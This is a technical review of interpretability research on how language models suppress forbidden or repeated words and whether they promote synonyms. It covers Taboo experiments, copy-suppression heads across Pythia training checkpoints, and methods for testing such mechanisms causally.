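The game of Taboo requires a player to describe a target word without using certain related words. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, used 194 Italian cards to compare three ways of forbidding words:

- **In the prompt.** The instructions listed the forbidden words and told the model to avoid them and any word with the same root.
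- **By blocking tokens.** One version set the logits of all matching tokens to minus infinity in advance. The other let the model write freely, but went back and blocked a token whenever it completed a forbidden word.
- **By editing features.** The researchers found the sparse autoencoder feature that responded most to each forbidden word and pushed the residual stream away from the average of those features. The prompt didn't mention the forbidden words.

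The table below gives the results for Gemma 3 4B. The last column shows how often the target was among the same model's ten most likely guesses when given the description.

| Method | Descriptions that followed the rules | Used a forbidden word exactly | Target in the top ten guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | 52.1% | 24.7% |
| Prompt | 91.2% | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% | 0% | 17.5% |
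| Words blocked as they appeared | 96.4% | 0% | 17.0% |
| Edited features | 55.7% | 31.4% | 21.1% |

Blocking tokens only suppresses them, so any synonym that replaces a blocked word at that step was already the next most likely choice. The resulting descriptions were still easier for Gemma to guess than those from the prompt method. A model can therefore produce usable substitutes without any component that promotes them in response to a ban.

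Human guessers showed a similar pattern, identifying the target from 38 per cent of descriptions with blocked tokens, 31 per cent with edited features and 23 per cent with the prompt method. But the percentages imply only about 63, 29 and 64 descriptions, so the differences could be due to chance. The result for edited features is also hard to interpret because many of those descriptions contained forbidden words, which make the target easier to guess.

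When a word is blocked, the next most likely word isn't always a good substitute. With tokens blocked in advance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the target word itself in 17.5 per cent of descriptions when it answered without reasoning first, compared with 12.9 per cent with no restriction. When the prompt listed the forbidden words, the figure fell to 3.1 per cent, although the prompt didn't explicitly forbid the target. The ban may have spread from the listed words to the related target, as it spread from "Football" to "Futbol", or the list may have made the kind of game clearer.

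In the human study, about 45 per cent of the descriptions produced by editing features switched from Italian to another language, compared with 6 per cent when the researchers blocked tokens. The features for the forbidden words may also have carried information about Italian, so that pushing away from them removed the language along with the words. The edit may also have disrupted the model more generally. In either case, editing a feature that responds to a word doesn't necessarily affect only that word's meaning.

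When gpt-oss-20b reasoned before answering, the share of descriptions that followed the rules in the prompt rose from 72 to 97 per cent. But a model that reasons can write "little" in its reasoning and then copy it into the answer, in which case the logit of "little" would rise through ordinary copying. Studies of how a model finds a synonym in a single step should therefore switch reasoning off.

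### Whether anything promotes the substitutes

None of these experiments shows that banning a word actively promotes its synonyms. The evidence from Llama 2 suggests that it doesn't, and the results for Qwen concern only the forbidden word. The probes show that the forbidden word's meaning can stay active, which would keep its synonyms available as candidates, but the same would be true if the ban only lowered the forbidden word's probability.

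The closest evidence that related words' logits rise comes from models trained to keep a word secret. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned models to give hints about a word without ever writing it. The logit lens often gave the secret word a high probability in the middle-to-late layers. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model's logits with the original model's on ordinary text. In a model whose secret word was "smile", the words whose logits rose included "photos" and "selfies". These words are associated with "smile" but aren't synonyms, and the training rewarded hints directly, so the result doesn't show that suppressing "smile" raised their logits.

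Token blocking provides a simple test for prompted bans. A researcher runs the model twice on a sentence it would normally complete with "small", once with a ban on "small" and once with a ban on "music". In the second run, the researcher also sets the logit of "small" to minus infinity. The result is the prediction to expect from the first run if the ban on "small" only removed that word.

Suppose "little" is 20 times as likely as "old" in the blocked run. If it is 80 times as likely under the real ban, its logit has risen by 1.4 relative to "old", so the ban has promoted it. If it is only 5 times as likely, the ban has lowered "little" too. The comparison should include every prompt, even those on which the ban fails, because keeping only the successes would favour sentences in which a synonym was already a strong candidate.

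## Following suppression through training

Researchers can find in a finished model that one component lowers "small" and another raises "little", but they need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to see whether it learned the two effects together. Most of the work on suppression uses the Pythia models, which have 154 public checkpoints each, 11 from the first 512 training steps and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens.

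If a single head lowers "small" and raises "little" by writing one vector, both effects should appear as that head forms. If they appear thousands of steps apart, one must have been useful without the other. But timing alone can't show whether one mechanism produces both effects. A head could learn suppression first and add promotion later, and two unrelated mechanisms could form in the same few thousand steps, when a model is learning many things at once.

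### Why a model would learn to suppress words

Nobody has established why training produces suppressing heads. McDougall and colleagues suggest three reasons, which they call speculative, and a way to test each on checkpoints.

The heads might curb overconfidence. Suppose a model gives a token a probability of 99 per cent, and some component raises that token's logit by 2. The loss falls by only 0.009 if the token is correct, but rises by 1.99 if it is wrong. The extra confidence helps only if the model is right at least 99.6 per cent of the time, so a head that makes near-certain predictions less confident could lower the average loss.

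L10H7, the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small, behaves as this explanation predicts. Most heads reduce the entropy of the model's predictions, concentrating probability on fewer words, but L10H7 increases it and is the clearest outlier. McDougall and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well the probabilities a model assigns match how often its predictions are correct. On their scale, 0 is perfect calibration and 1 is a model that always puts all its probability on one word. L10H7 lowers GPT-2 Small's score, while most heads raise it.

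They add that removing L10H7 turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. This sentence probably has the direction reversed, because their own measurement shows that the head reduces overconfidence, so removing it should make the model more overconfident. In any case, a head that lowers leading candidates will usually flatten the prediction, regardless of why the head formed. A better test would check whether, at a checkpoint where the head is just forming, the wrong words it lowers have probabilities close to 1.

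Another possibility is that the heads undo naive copying. Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so early heads may learn to copy them indiscriminately, and later heads may correct mistakes such as predicting "love" after "All's fair in love and". If this is right, suppressing heads should form at about the same time as copying heads or soon after.

The last explanation applies to models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does. In such a model, the starting embedding of "small" has a large dot product with the unembedding vector of "small", which amounts to predicting that the word will follow itself. Suppressing heads may cancel this prediction. If so, they should mostly attend to the current token early in training. The strongest suppressing heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in models with a shared matrix, but Pythia has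 separate matrices and still has such heads, though weaker ones. The separate matrices may not be why they are weaker, since Pythia was also trained without dropout (randomly switching off parts of the model during training).

All three explanations are consistent with L10H7 not suppressing function words. These words have short unembedding vectors, which probably make confident predictions and self-prediction less likely, and one occurrence of "of" is little help in predicting whether it will appear again.

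None of these explanations shows why a model would raise "little" when it lowers "small". A head that formed for one of these reasons could still acquire that effect later, because its main use in the finished model may differ from its original use. McDougall and colleagues make this point about L10H7, whose suppression of related word forms may have developed after the head first formed.

### A window in which copying wins

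In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed several kinds of attention head through the training of the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, or roughly step 1,000. Name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Copy-suppression heads appeared on the same timescale, but at varying speeds and strengths.

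These dates are compatible with suppression being a response to copying, but they are too coarse to show which came first. Tracing a single head can also be misleading, because the model can keep a function after that head loses it. In Pythia 160M, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model's performance held up because other heads took over.

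Dahiya and Blondin separated copying from suppression in the Pythia models with the suppressing heads described earlier. They used sentences in which John gives something to Mary, so "Mary" is the correct next word and "John" is the repeated name. The correct name's *lead* is its logit minus the repeated name's logit. An untrained model picks the correct name about half the time.

Pythia 160M's accuracy falls to 31.7 per cent at step 2,000, then climbs to nearly 100 per cent. The 410M model reaches its lowest point, 29.3 per cent, at the same step, and the 1B model reaches 36.3 per cent at step 1,000. Meanwhile, the 160M model's loss on ordinary text keeps falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. Accuracy also falls below 50 per cent in nine other 160M runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, and with new names and sentences.

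The effect is in how the model ranks the two names, though, and it rarely predicts either one. At its lowest point, the 160M model gives the repeated name a probability of 2.4 per cent and the correct name 1.2 per cent, and its top prediction is neither name in almost 99 per cent of prompts.

### Testing whether copying heads cause the error

To find the heads responsible, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in turn and looked for heads whose replacement made the correct name more likely. They ranked these heads on a second set of prompts, settled on a final list, and tested the whole group on a third set.

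They used *control-mean replacement*, which replaces each head's output with its average over many prompts where no name repeats. The average covers many names in both orders, so it doesn't favour a particular one. These prompts shared no names or sentence templates with the test prompts. Using the output from a single other prompt would have been misleading. If that prompt contained "Alice", the heads might make "Alice" more likely, and "John" could lose probability to it even if copying had done no harm.

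They also wanted to know whether the correct name gained on names in general or only on the repeated one. Their *three-name margin* adds a name that isn't in the prompt:

$$\text{margin}_3 = z_{\text{correct}} - \max(z_{\text{repeated}},\, z_{\text{unrelated}}).$$

Suppose the logits of "Mary", "John" and "Alice" are 2, 3 and 1, and an intervention changes them to 2, 0 and 3. The lead of "Mary" over "John" rises from −1 to +2, but the three-name margin stays at −1 because "Alice" is now the highest-scoring alternative to "Mary", with the same logit "John" had before.

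These are the results at each model's lowest point, including a 160M model that the researchers trained themselves with more frequent checkpoints:

| Model | Heads replaced | Change in lead | Change in three-name margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, trained by the researchers | 12 | +0.180 | +0.115 |
| 160M | 21 | +0.804 | +0.501 |
| 410M | 17 | +0.285 | +0.226 |
| 1B | 22 | +0.381 | +0.139 |

The 95 per cent intervals for the lead are above zero in all four models, but those for the three-name margin are above zero only in the released 160M and 410M models. The intervals are wide partly because the test prompts came from only three or four groups of sentence templates.

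In the released 160M model, the chosen set of heads changed the lead by 1.092, while 200 other sets with similar attention and outputs changed it by at most 0.056 on the same prompts. In the researchers' own model, the chosen set changed the lead by 0.319 and the other sets by up to 0.316, so the evidence that these particular heads matter is much weaker there.

A further experiment shows that the heads copy names and don't just respond to repetition. The researchers left the prompt unchanged but replaced the value vectors the heads read from the first mention of the repeated name with those from a prompt that had a different name there. In the released 160M model, this lowered the logit of the repeated name by 2.03 and raised that of the substituted name by 2.26. The other models showed smaller changes in the same directions.

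The three-name margin would not be enough to show that a synonym was promoted. If an intervention lowers the logit for "John" from 3 to 0 and leaves "Mary" at 2 and "Alice" at 1, the margin rises from −1 to +1 even though the logit for "Mary" has not changed. A synonym study therefore has to report each word's logit separately.

### The suppressing head develops later

Dahiya and Blondin took the head that most helped each finished model to reject the repeated name and traced it back through the checkpoints. In the 160M model, this is L8H9:

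| Training step | Attention to the second mention of the repeated name | Projection onto that name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head is almost inactive when the model is at its worst and becomes active by the next checkpoint, as accuracy begins to recover. The researchers compared the copying heads with a larger group of suppressing heads in their own 160M model, using the same intervention for both. The copying heads were reliably harmful from step 1,800, while the suppressing heads were reliably helpful only from step 6,000.

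To test whether the head's development helps cause the recovery, the researchers copied its weights from the finished model into the same head at the lowest point. They changed nothing else, so the head still received the early model's activations. In the 160M model, the correct name's lead rose from −0.75 to +0.85, 35 per cent of the way to the finished model's lead. The same change closed 68 per cent of the gap in the 410M model and 41 per cent in the 1B model.

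Transplanting eight random heads recovered at most 11 per cent. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 left the 160M model's accuracy at 36 per cent, so weak output didn't explain the early head's failure. The head had not yet learned the task, although the early model already supplied much of the information the finished head needs.

In the 410M model, the researchers also transplanted the eight heads that most strongly raise the correct name, which increased recovery from 68 to 88 per cent. Even in this simple task, then, the model uses different heads to lower the wrong name and raise the correct one.

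The order seems to hold in GPT-2 as well. In two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford, information about the repeated name was already harmful at step 1,500, when replacing the future suppressing head changed the lead by only about 0.002. In the finished models, replacing that head reduced the lead by 1.93 and 1.51. Each GPT-2 model uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, while Pythia uses separate matrices, so the order doesn't depend on whether the matrix is shared.

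### What the order says about the three explanations

The naive-copying explanation fits these results best, because copying does harm before suppression develops. But the other explanations are also consistent with this order, and the traced heads may not be copy-suppression heads in the strict sense. At step 2,000, the 160M model already preferred the repeated name, yet L8H9 gave that name less than 1 per cent of its attention.

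The results count slightly against the overconfidence explanation, because a name with a probability of 2.4 per cent is far from certain. But the head learned from all the training text, and the model may have been overconfident about other words.

Dahiya and Blondin don't claim to know why copying comes first. Suppression may be useless until the model has something to suppress, or the training data may determine the order. To explore the second possibility, they trained tiny transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90 to 98 per cent of the examples, the answer was the last symbol. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first and the answer was the middle one. All ten runs fell below chance on the rare examples. A common copying rule with rare exceptions is therefore enough to produce the dip, though the experiment doesn't show that Pythia's dip has this cause.

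Models don't always recover. The researchers also trained two small models only on ordinary web text. Both came to favour the repeated name for long stretches of training, and neither developed a strong preference for the correct one.

### Training with less copying

Şahin and colleagues trained models to copy less by leaving predictable repetitions out of the loss. Among the heads examined, these models had more suppressing heads than models trained with the usual loss, probably because the altered loss rewarded them for not repeating. If suppressing heads existed only to correct other heads' copying, the altered models should have had fewer. The number of suppressing heads may depend on how often repetition is wrong in the training text rather than on how strongly other heads copy. The altered models still did some copying, though, so their suppressing heads may have had something to correct.

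Learning from less text does not explain why the models copied less. As a control, Şahin and colleagues trained another model with the same number of tokens left out, but chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for the normal model and 13.3 per cent for the model that left out repetitions.

The researchers also tested how well the altered 1B model could still produce words that aren't in the prompt. They used 34 tasks that require this, such as translation, antonyms and synonyms, with five examples each. The altered model averaged 19.5 per cent accuracy and the normal one 20.6. Some of the normal model's success came from copying answers out of the examples. When the examples never included the correct answer, the altered model did better, scoring 22.1 per cent against 15.1. The stricter version, which also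 left out near-repetitions, scored 12.8.

In larger models with 2.8 billion parameters, the altered training raised accuracy on synonyms from 3.0 to 4.9 per cent and on antonyms from 2.3 to 7.9 per cent. Concept induction heads and the heads that carry function vectors both formed without strong copying. The parts of a model most likely to promote a synonym therefore don't seem to depend on the model first learning to copy exactly.

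### Dating the promotion of synonyms

The Pythia study shows when suppression appears during training, but not when synonym promotion does, because it uses names, which have no synonyms. The correct name is already in the prompt, so a head can make it more likely by copying it. Copying can't produce "little" from `A synonym of "small" is "`, because the word isn't in the prompt, so the model has to produce it some other way.

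The closest available dates are for heads that carry function vectors, since these vectors can specify which relation a model applies. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that these heads appear in Pythia around step 16,000, compared with around step 1,000 for induction heads. Some induction heads become function-vector heads during training, but the reverse never happens. They speculate that induction heads make function-vector heads easier to learn. The results from training with less copying make a strong version of this idea unlikely.

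These dates suggest that suppression develops well before the signal to produce a synonym, but they are averages over dozens of tasks, and other measures give earlier dates. In extra training runs by Şahin and colleagues, accuracy on tasks that require new words began to rise at about step 3,000, with or without the altered loss. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) tracked heads that promote words related to the one they attend to in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*. For grammatical relations, some of these heads began to develop at the start of training and others after 1,000 to 2,000 steps. Models could therefore begin to promote related words before, during or after the period in which suppression develops.

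### The same experiment with synonyms

The version of this experiment that takes the least compute needs no prompts. Elhelo and Geva scanned Pythia 12B and found some heads that raise synonyms and some that lower the word they attend to. Repeating the scan at every training checkpoint would show when each group formed. If any head belongs to both groups, its OV matrix at each checkpoint would show whether it acquired the two effects at the same time.

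To find out when the model uses these heads, researchers would need to run a set of synonym prompts at each checkpoint. Accuracy is a poor measure because the 1B models above almost never gave the expected synonym. Logits can change long before the answer does, so it's better to track the logits of the source word, its synonyms, its antonyms and unrelated words. Early copying may raise "small" and, to a lesser extent, "little", so a rise in "little" shows promotion of the right meaning only if "little" also rises more than "big".

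Researchers could next choose the components that most lower the source word in the finished model and, separately, those that most raise its synonyms relative to antonyms, then trace both sets back through training. They should also repeat the search at each checkpoint, because heads can exchange roles. For the control mean, they could average each component's output over the same request with many unrelated source words, which would keep the instruction but remove the meaning of "small".

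The transplant is the most informative part. If moving a fully trained head into an early checkpoint lowers "small" and raises "little" relative to both "big" and unrelated words, then the head's weights are enough to produce both effects in a model that had not yet learned to do so. If only "small" falls, the head suppresses the word and something else must promote the synonym. A transplant with no effect would be harder to interpret. L8H9 could work in the early 160M model because that model already tracked which name had appeared, but a head that turns "small" into "little" may need a representation of meaning that the early model hasn't yet developed.

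## Testing the mechanism causally and avoiding false positives

A scan of the weights or a search through prompts may turn up a component that seems to lower "small" and raise "little". Researchers have to intervene on the component to find out whether it does both. They should first write down how they expect the intervention to affect each group of words, because afterwards almost any result will seem to fit one of the four designs.

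### Fixing the choice of components

Researchers should choose the components using one set of prompts and measure the effects they report on another. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. Suppose none of them affects "little", but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest measured effect would then average about 0.26, while the same head's effect on new prompts would average zero. An effect that nearly vanishes on new prompts was probably due to chance.

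*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* chose circuits for subject-verb agreement using 300 pairs of sentences per task and tested them on 40 others. A similar split for synonyms should keep all the words in a synonym family in the same set. If "small" is in the first set and "little" is in the second, the test is easier than it appears because it reuses a meaning from the set used to choose the circuit.

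Prompts with the same template aren't independent, so a thousand prompts built from three templates provide little evidence about whether an effect extends to a fourth. Dahiya and Blondin calculated their intervals by resampling templates first and then prompts within each template. A synonym study should resample source words in the same way.

### Scoring all the words

The next step is to run the new prompts without any intervention and record the logits of all six groups of words as the baseline for later changes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), a study of how models judge statements true or false, averaged the logits of up to five forms of each answer, such as "true", "True" and "TRUE", and dropped any form that the model splits into several tokens.

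Averaging over a word's forms keeps the result from depending on one spelling, but it can hide a narrow effect. If a component lowers one form of "small" by 2 and leaves the other four unchanged, the average falls by only 0.4, so each form is worth reporting separately as well.

Surface variants of a word should never count as its synonyms. If "Small" were on the synonym list for "small", a component that lowers "small" and raises "Small" would appear to suppress the word and promote a synonym, although it had only changed the capitalisation.

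### Removing the component

Replacing the component's output with its control mean removes the part specific to the source word. If the component both suppresses "small" and promotes its synonyms, "small" should rise, and "little" and "tiny" should fall relative to unrelated words. If "little" rises too, the component had been lowering it. If every word moves towards the average, the intervention has probably just damaged the model.

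The choice of replacement matters because ablation doesn't always remove a signal. Ahmad and colleagues measure each replacement on a scale they call the *dose*. If a component's activation is $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, then replacing it with the value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. If a neuron's activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one, setting it to 2 on the true statement removes the signal. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength. In the experiments, mean ablation gave a dose close to 0 on average, but not for every pair of prompts.

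Two controls help show that the effect belongs to the chosen components. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) repeated its interventions on an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. It also replaced the chosen heads' outputs with outputs from a prompt with the same rule but unrelated tokens. For synonyms, the second control would use a prompt that makes the same request about a different word. If the output from that prompt supports "little" as well as the original output did, the component isn't responding to "small".

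The experiment is also worth running in the other direction, by inserting the component's normal output while the rest of the model processes a prompt with different words. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directions in GPT-2 Small on the name task, in which "Mary" is the right answer and "John" is the repeated name. Removing the normal output of L9H9, one of the name mover heads, reduced the right name's lead by only 0.29, while inserting that output into a prompt with three unrelated names increased the lead by 2.58.

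By contrast, the heads that detect the repeated name have almost no effect when inserted on their own, because they work only through other heads that also need the original prompt. A component can therefore fail an insertion test and still be part of the mechanism.

### Self-repair

The small effect of removing L9H9 is an example of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing the change in a word's logit with the change in the ablated component's own direct effect:

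$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta z_w - \Delta \text{DE}.$$

For example, if ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have restored 0.3.

In the name task, self-repair hides most of the name movers' effect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name movers, and the correct name's lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of eight *backup heads* rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

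McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head contributes to this compensation. If a head's direct effect on the lead is $x_c$ before the name movers are gone and $y_c$ afterwards, its share is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

where the sum covers everything after the name movers. The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, account for 39 per cent. They lower "Mary" less once the name movers no longer predict it, so its logit partly recovers.

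Backup heads restore the same logit in a different way:

| Type of head | When the name movers predict "Mary" | When the name movers are gone | Effect of attending to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | Attends to "Mary" more | Attends to "Mary" less | Lowers "Mary" |
| Backup head | Attends to "Mary" less | Attends to "Mary" more | Raises "Mary" |

The two types also differ in what they respond to. When the name movers are gone, the input to the later heads changes. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of that change along the unembedding vector of "Mary". Most backup heads responded almost as before, so they must rely on something other than the prediction of "Mary".

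Some backup heads are active even when the name movers are working. Wang and colleagues found that four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that three of those four have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Whether a head helps or harms an answer can also depend on which other heads are working. When the name movers are removed, L11H2, another of the eight, switches from lowering the right name's lead by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24, and L10H7 switches from lowering it by 1.25 to raising it by 0.27.

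In the synonym task, self-repair could hide either half of the mechanism. If researchers ablate one head that suppresses "small", another may keep that word's logit low, as L11H10 can when L10H7 is ablated. If they ablate a component that promotes "little", a backup may raise that word's logit instead. In both cases, the ablated component would look unimportant even though it affects the logit in the normal model.

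### Compensation without a backup

Some self-repair comes from the rescaling that a model applies before it computes logits. If $S$ is the scale the model divides by before the ablation and $S'$ is the scale afterwards, and no other component responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

$$\Delta z_w = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z_w + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \text{DE}.$$

Here $z_w$ is measured relative to the average logit. Removing a head often shortens the final vector, which makes $S/S'$ greater than 1 and raises logits that were already high. If the ratio is 1.02, the word's logit is 15 and the head's direct effect was 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling offsets more than half the effect.

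Rescaling can also look like an effect on synonyms. With the same ratio, a synonym with a logit of 12 gains 0.24, and an unrelated control word with a logit of 5 gains 0.10. The synonym rises relative to the control, as if the ablated head had been lowering the synonym, even if the head had no direct effect on either word.

Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling makes up for 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they examined. The results may differ because Ahmad and colleagues swapped activations between matched prompts, which need not shorten the vector, while Rushing and Nanda inserted outputs from unrelated text.

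MLP neurons can also compensate for a removed head. Suppose an earlier head raises a word's score by 1 and a later neuron responds by lowering it by 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this compensation, but that these neurons vary from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia 160M, each neuron in the last layer was among the ten strongest compensators in at most 16 per cent of the cases studied.

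Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it has one: the compensating parts already oppose the component in the normal model, and ablation only releases that opposition. In four models, they gradually varied the few neurons that carry most of the true-or-false signal. Of 81 later directions, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to how much the neurons were varied, and 52 of those worked against the signal.

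The copy-suppression heads fit this account well because they are active before any ablation. But Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task with a one-word answer, and the proportional rule held only within the natural range of activations, so their explanation may not apply to self-repair in general.

### Freezing the later components

Freezing the later components prevents them from compensating when an earlier component is ablated. Researchers save the later components' outputs from a normal run, then insert them into a second run in which the earlier component is ablated. The change in the logits is that component's direct effect. If ablation has a large effect when the later components are frozen and a small one when they are free, their compensation, called self-repair, explains the difference.

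Gong and colleagues ran a narrower version of this test. After removing the name movers, they froze only the eight known backup heads, and the right name's lead fell by a further 0.57. This tripled the apparent effect of removing the name movers, from 0.28 to about 0.85.

The same paper also offers a way to find unidentified backups. It measures how much each head matters in the normal model and again after the name movers are removed, then ranks the heads by the increase. Known backups ranked above other heads in 94 per cent of comparisons, against 67 per cent for the best method that used only the normal model. When other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed instead, the 94 per cent fell to 40, which is worse than guessing. Freezing the rescaling factor raised the original result from 94 to 98 per cent.

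For the synonym task, the ranking would need to account for changes in the logits of "small" and "little" separately. Gong and colleagues' measure combines changes in all the logits and ignores their direction, so it doesn't distinguish backup suppressors from backup promoters.

Freezing heads can also hide a real effect. If the word "synonym" creates a signal that acts only by redirecting later heads, freezing those heads makes the signal look irrelevant. A useful test therefore freezes only the suspected backup heads. Researchers can use the first set of prompts to decide which heads to freeze.

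### Swapping the source word

Ablation shows that a component matters, while a swap tests whether its effect depends on the source word. The cleanest swap leaves the prompt about "small" unchanged and replaces only the value vectors the head reads at that word with those from the same prompt about "fast". A head that both suppresses a word and promotes its synonyms should then switch from suppressing "small" and promoting "little" and "tiny" to suppressing "fast" and promoting "quick" and "rapid".

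If the suppression moves to "fast" but "little" stays where it was, something else promotes the synonym. If "small" rises but "fast" doesn't fall, the swap may only have disrupted the head. Dahiya and Blondin found that disruption can look much like a successful swap when they replaced the entire residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name, using Pythia 160M at its lowest point in training. Activations from a prompt with a different name in that position raised the correct name's lead by 0.95. Random vectors of the same length raised it by 0.92, so almost all the benefit came from destroying the original activations rather than supplying another name.

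A swap can't also serve as an ablation, because "little" may lose probability to "quick" even if the head never promoted "little". Ablating with the control mean avoids this problem. In a deliberate swap, the new word is part of the test, so neither it nor its synonyms can serve as unrelated controls.

### Removing one half

If one component suppresses a word and another promotes its synonym, researchers can ablate each one and check whether the other's effect remains. The two mechanisms are independent if ablating the suppressor restores the score of "small" without changing that of "little", and ablating the promoter lowers the score of "little" without changing the suppressor's output.

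Copy suppression complicates this test. A promoter that raises the whole group of words also raises "small", and this draws the suppressing head's attention. Ablating the promoter will therefore weaken the suppression even if the two effects come from different components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found such a dependence in the name task. Removing L8H6, a head that helps to steer the name movers, halved the amount by which L10H7 reduced the correct name's lead. Freezing the suppressing head's attention shows whether its output depends on the promoter in any other way.

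The test is less informative when one head produces both effects. In the earlier geometric example, a head changed "small" by −1 and "little" by +0.5. If researchers delete the part of its output that the two words share, the change to "little" becomes 0 and the change to "small" becomes −1.5. If they delete the part specific to "small", both changes become +0.5. Each effect survives the loss of the other, even though a single head produced both. A better test is to vary the head's attention to "small". At half the usual attention, both effects should be half as large.

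### Checking ordinary text and other prompts

A component can do what the account predicts on synonym prompts but something else everywhere else. McDougall and colleagues tested L10H7 on ordinary text by removing everything the head does except copy suppression and measuring how much of its effect remained. For a supposed synonym head, researchers could run the same test twice, first keeping only the push along the source word's vector, then adding back the directions of its synonyms. If adding the synonyms' directions recovers no more of the head's effect than adding the same number of unrelated words' directions, the head doesn't usually promote synonyms. Since the measure mostly ignores unlikely words, researchers should also check the synonyms' logits.

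A whole circuit needs tests for what it includes and what it leaves out. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses two metrics, both measured against a baseline with everything ablated. *Faithfulness* is the share of the model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and should be 1. *Completeness* is the share that remains when the circuit is ablated, and should be 0. A circuit with high faithfulness can still fail on completeness if it leaves out a second route to the same answer.

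These scores can be misleading on new prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the published name-task circuit on sentences where the right answer is repeated as well. In one of them, "Mary was happy" comes just before John gives someone a drink. The circuit supposedly works by excluding repeated names, so it should have failed:

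| Mentions of the right name | Full model's lead | Circuit's lead | Circuit's lead as a share of the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain because of the ablation. The circuit's repetition-detecting heads receive information from the second "John", but the ablation averages out what they would receive from other words, so they always exclude "John". In the full model, the same heads also receive information about the second "Mary".

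When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the longer sentences, they found all the original heads again, with some additional connections. The new circuits shared 92 and 85 per cent of their connections with the original, which lacked inputs that mattered only on the new prompts.

A synonym circuit could go wrong in the same way if ablation leaves "small" as the only word the circuit can read from the prompt. The test prompts should therefore vary the wording, as in `Another word for "small" is "`. Some should mention "little" beforehand, so that it is both a correct answer and a word the model may copy or suppress. A score well above 1 is a sign that the ablation is helping the circuit.

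### Other results that can mislead

Attention shows where a head reads, but not how much it changes the prediction. If full attention to "small" would lower that word's logit by 0.1, a head that gives it 90 per cent of its attention lowers the logit by only 0.09. Another head might give "small" just 10 per cent of its attention and still lower the logit by 0.5, because full attention would lower it by 5. Estimating a head's effect therefore requires both its attention share and what it writes, and the estimate has to be confirmed with an intervention.

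To tell whether a pattern explains why a word ban fails, researchers also need to check how often it appears when bans succeed. In the Qwen experiments on forbidden words, one attention pattern appeared in 90 per cent of failures but also in 93 per cent of successes, so it can't explain the failures.

Strong steering can show what a component is able to do without showing what it normally does. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Ahmad and colleagues found a component that normally opposed the correct true-or-false answer by 5.7. When they pushed the main signal far past full reversal, the component supported the answer by 8.7. A researcher who tried only the strongest setting would have wrongly concluded that the component normally supports the correct answer. To avoid this error, researchers can test several strengths, including some within the natural range, and check that the effect grows steadily from zero.

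Attribution graphs can miss both the "synonym" signal and the suppression of the original word. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention fixed when they build the graphs and when they test them, so neither step can detect a "synonym" signal that works by redirecting attention. Their graphs also show only active features. If the model prevents a feature that promotes "small" from becoming active, the graph won't contain that feature, even though its inactivity may be the reason the model avoids the word. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of prompts and examining the features that are active in at least one prompt of each pair. A request to repeat "small" would pair well with the request for a synonym.

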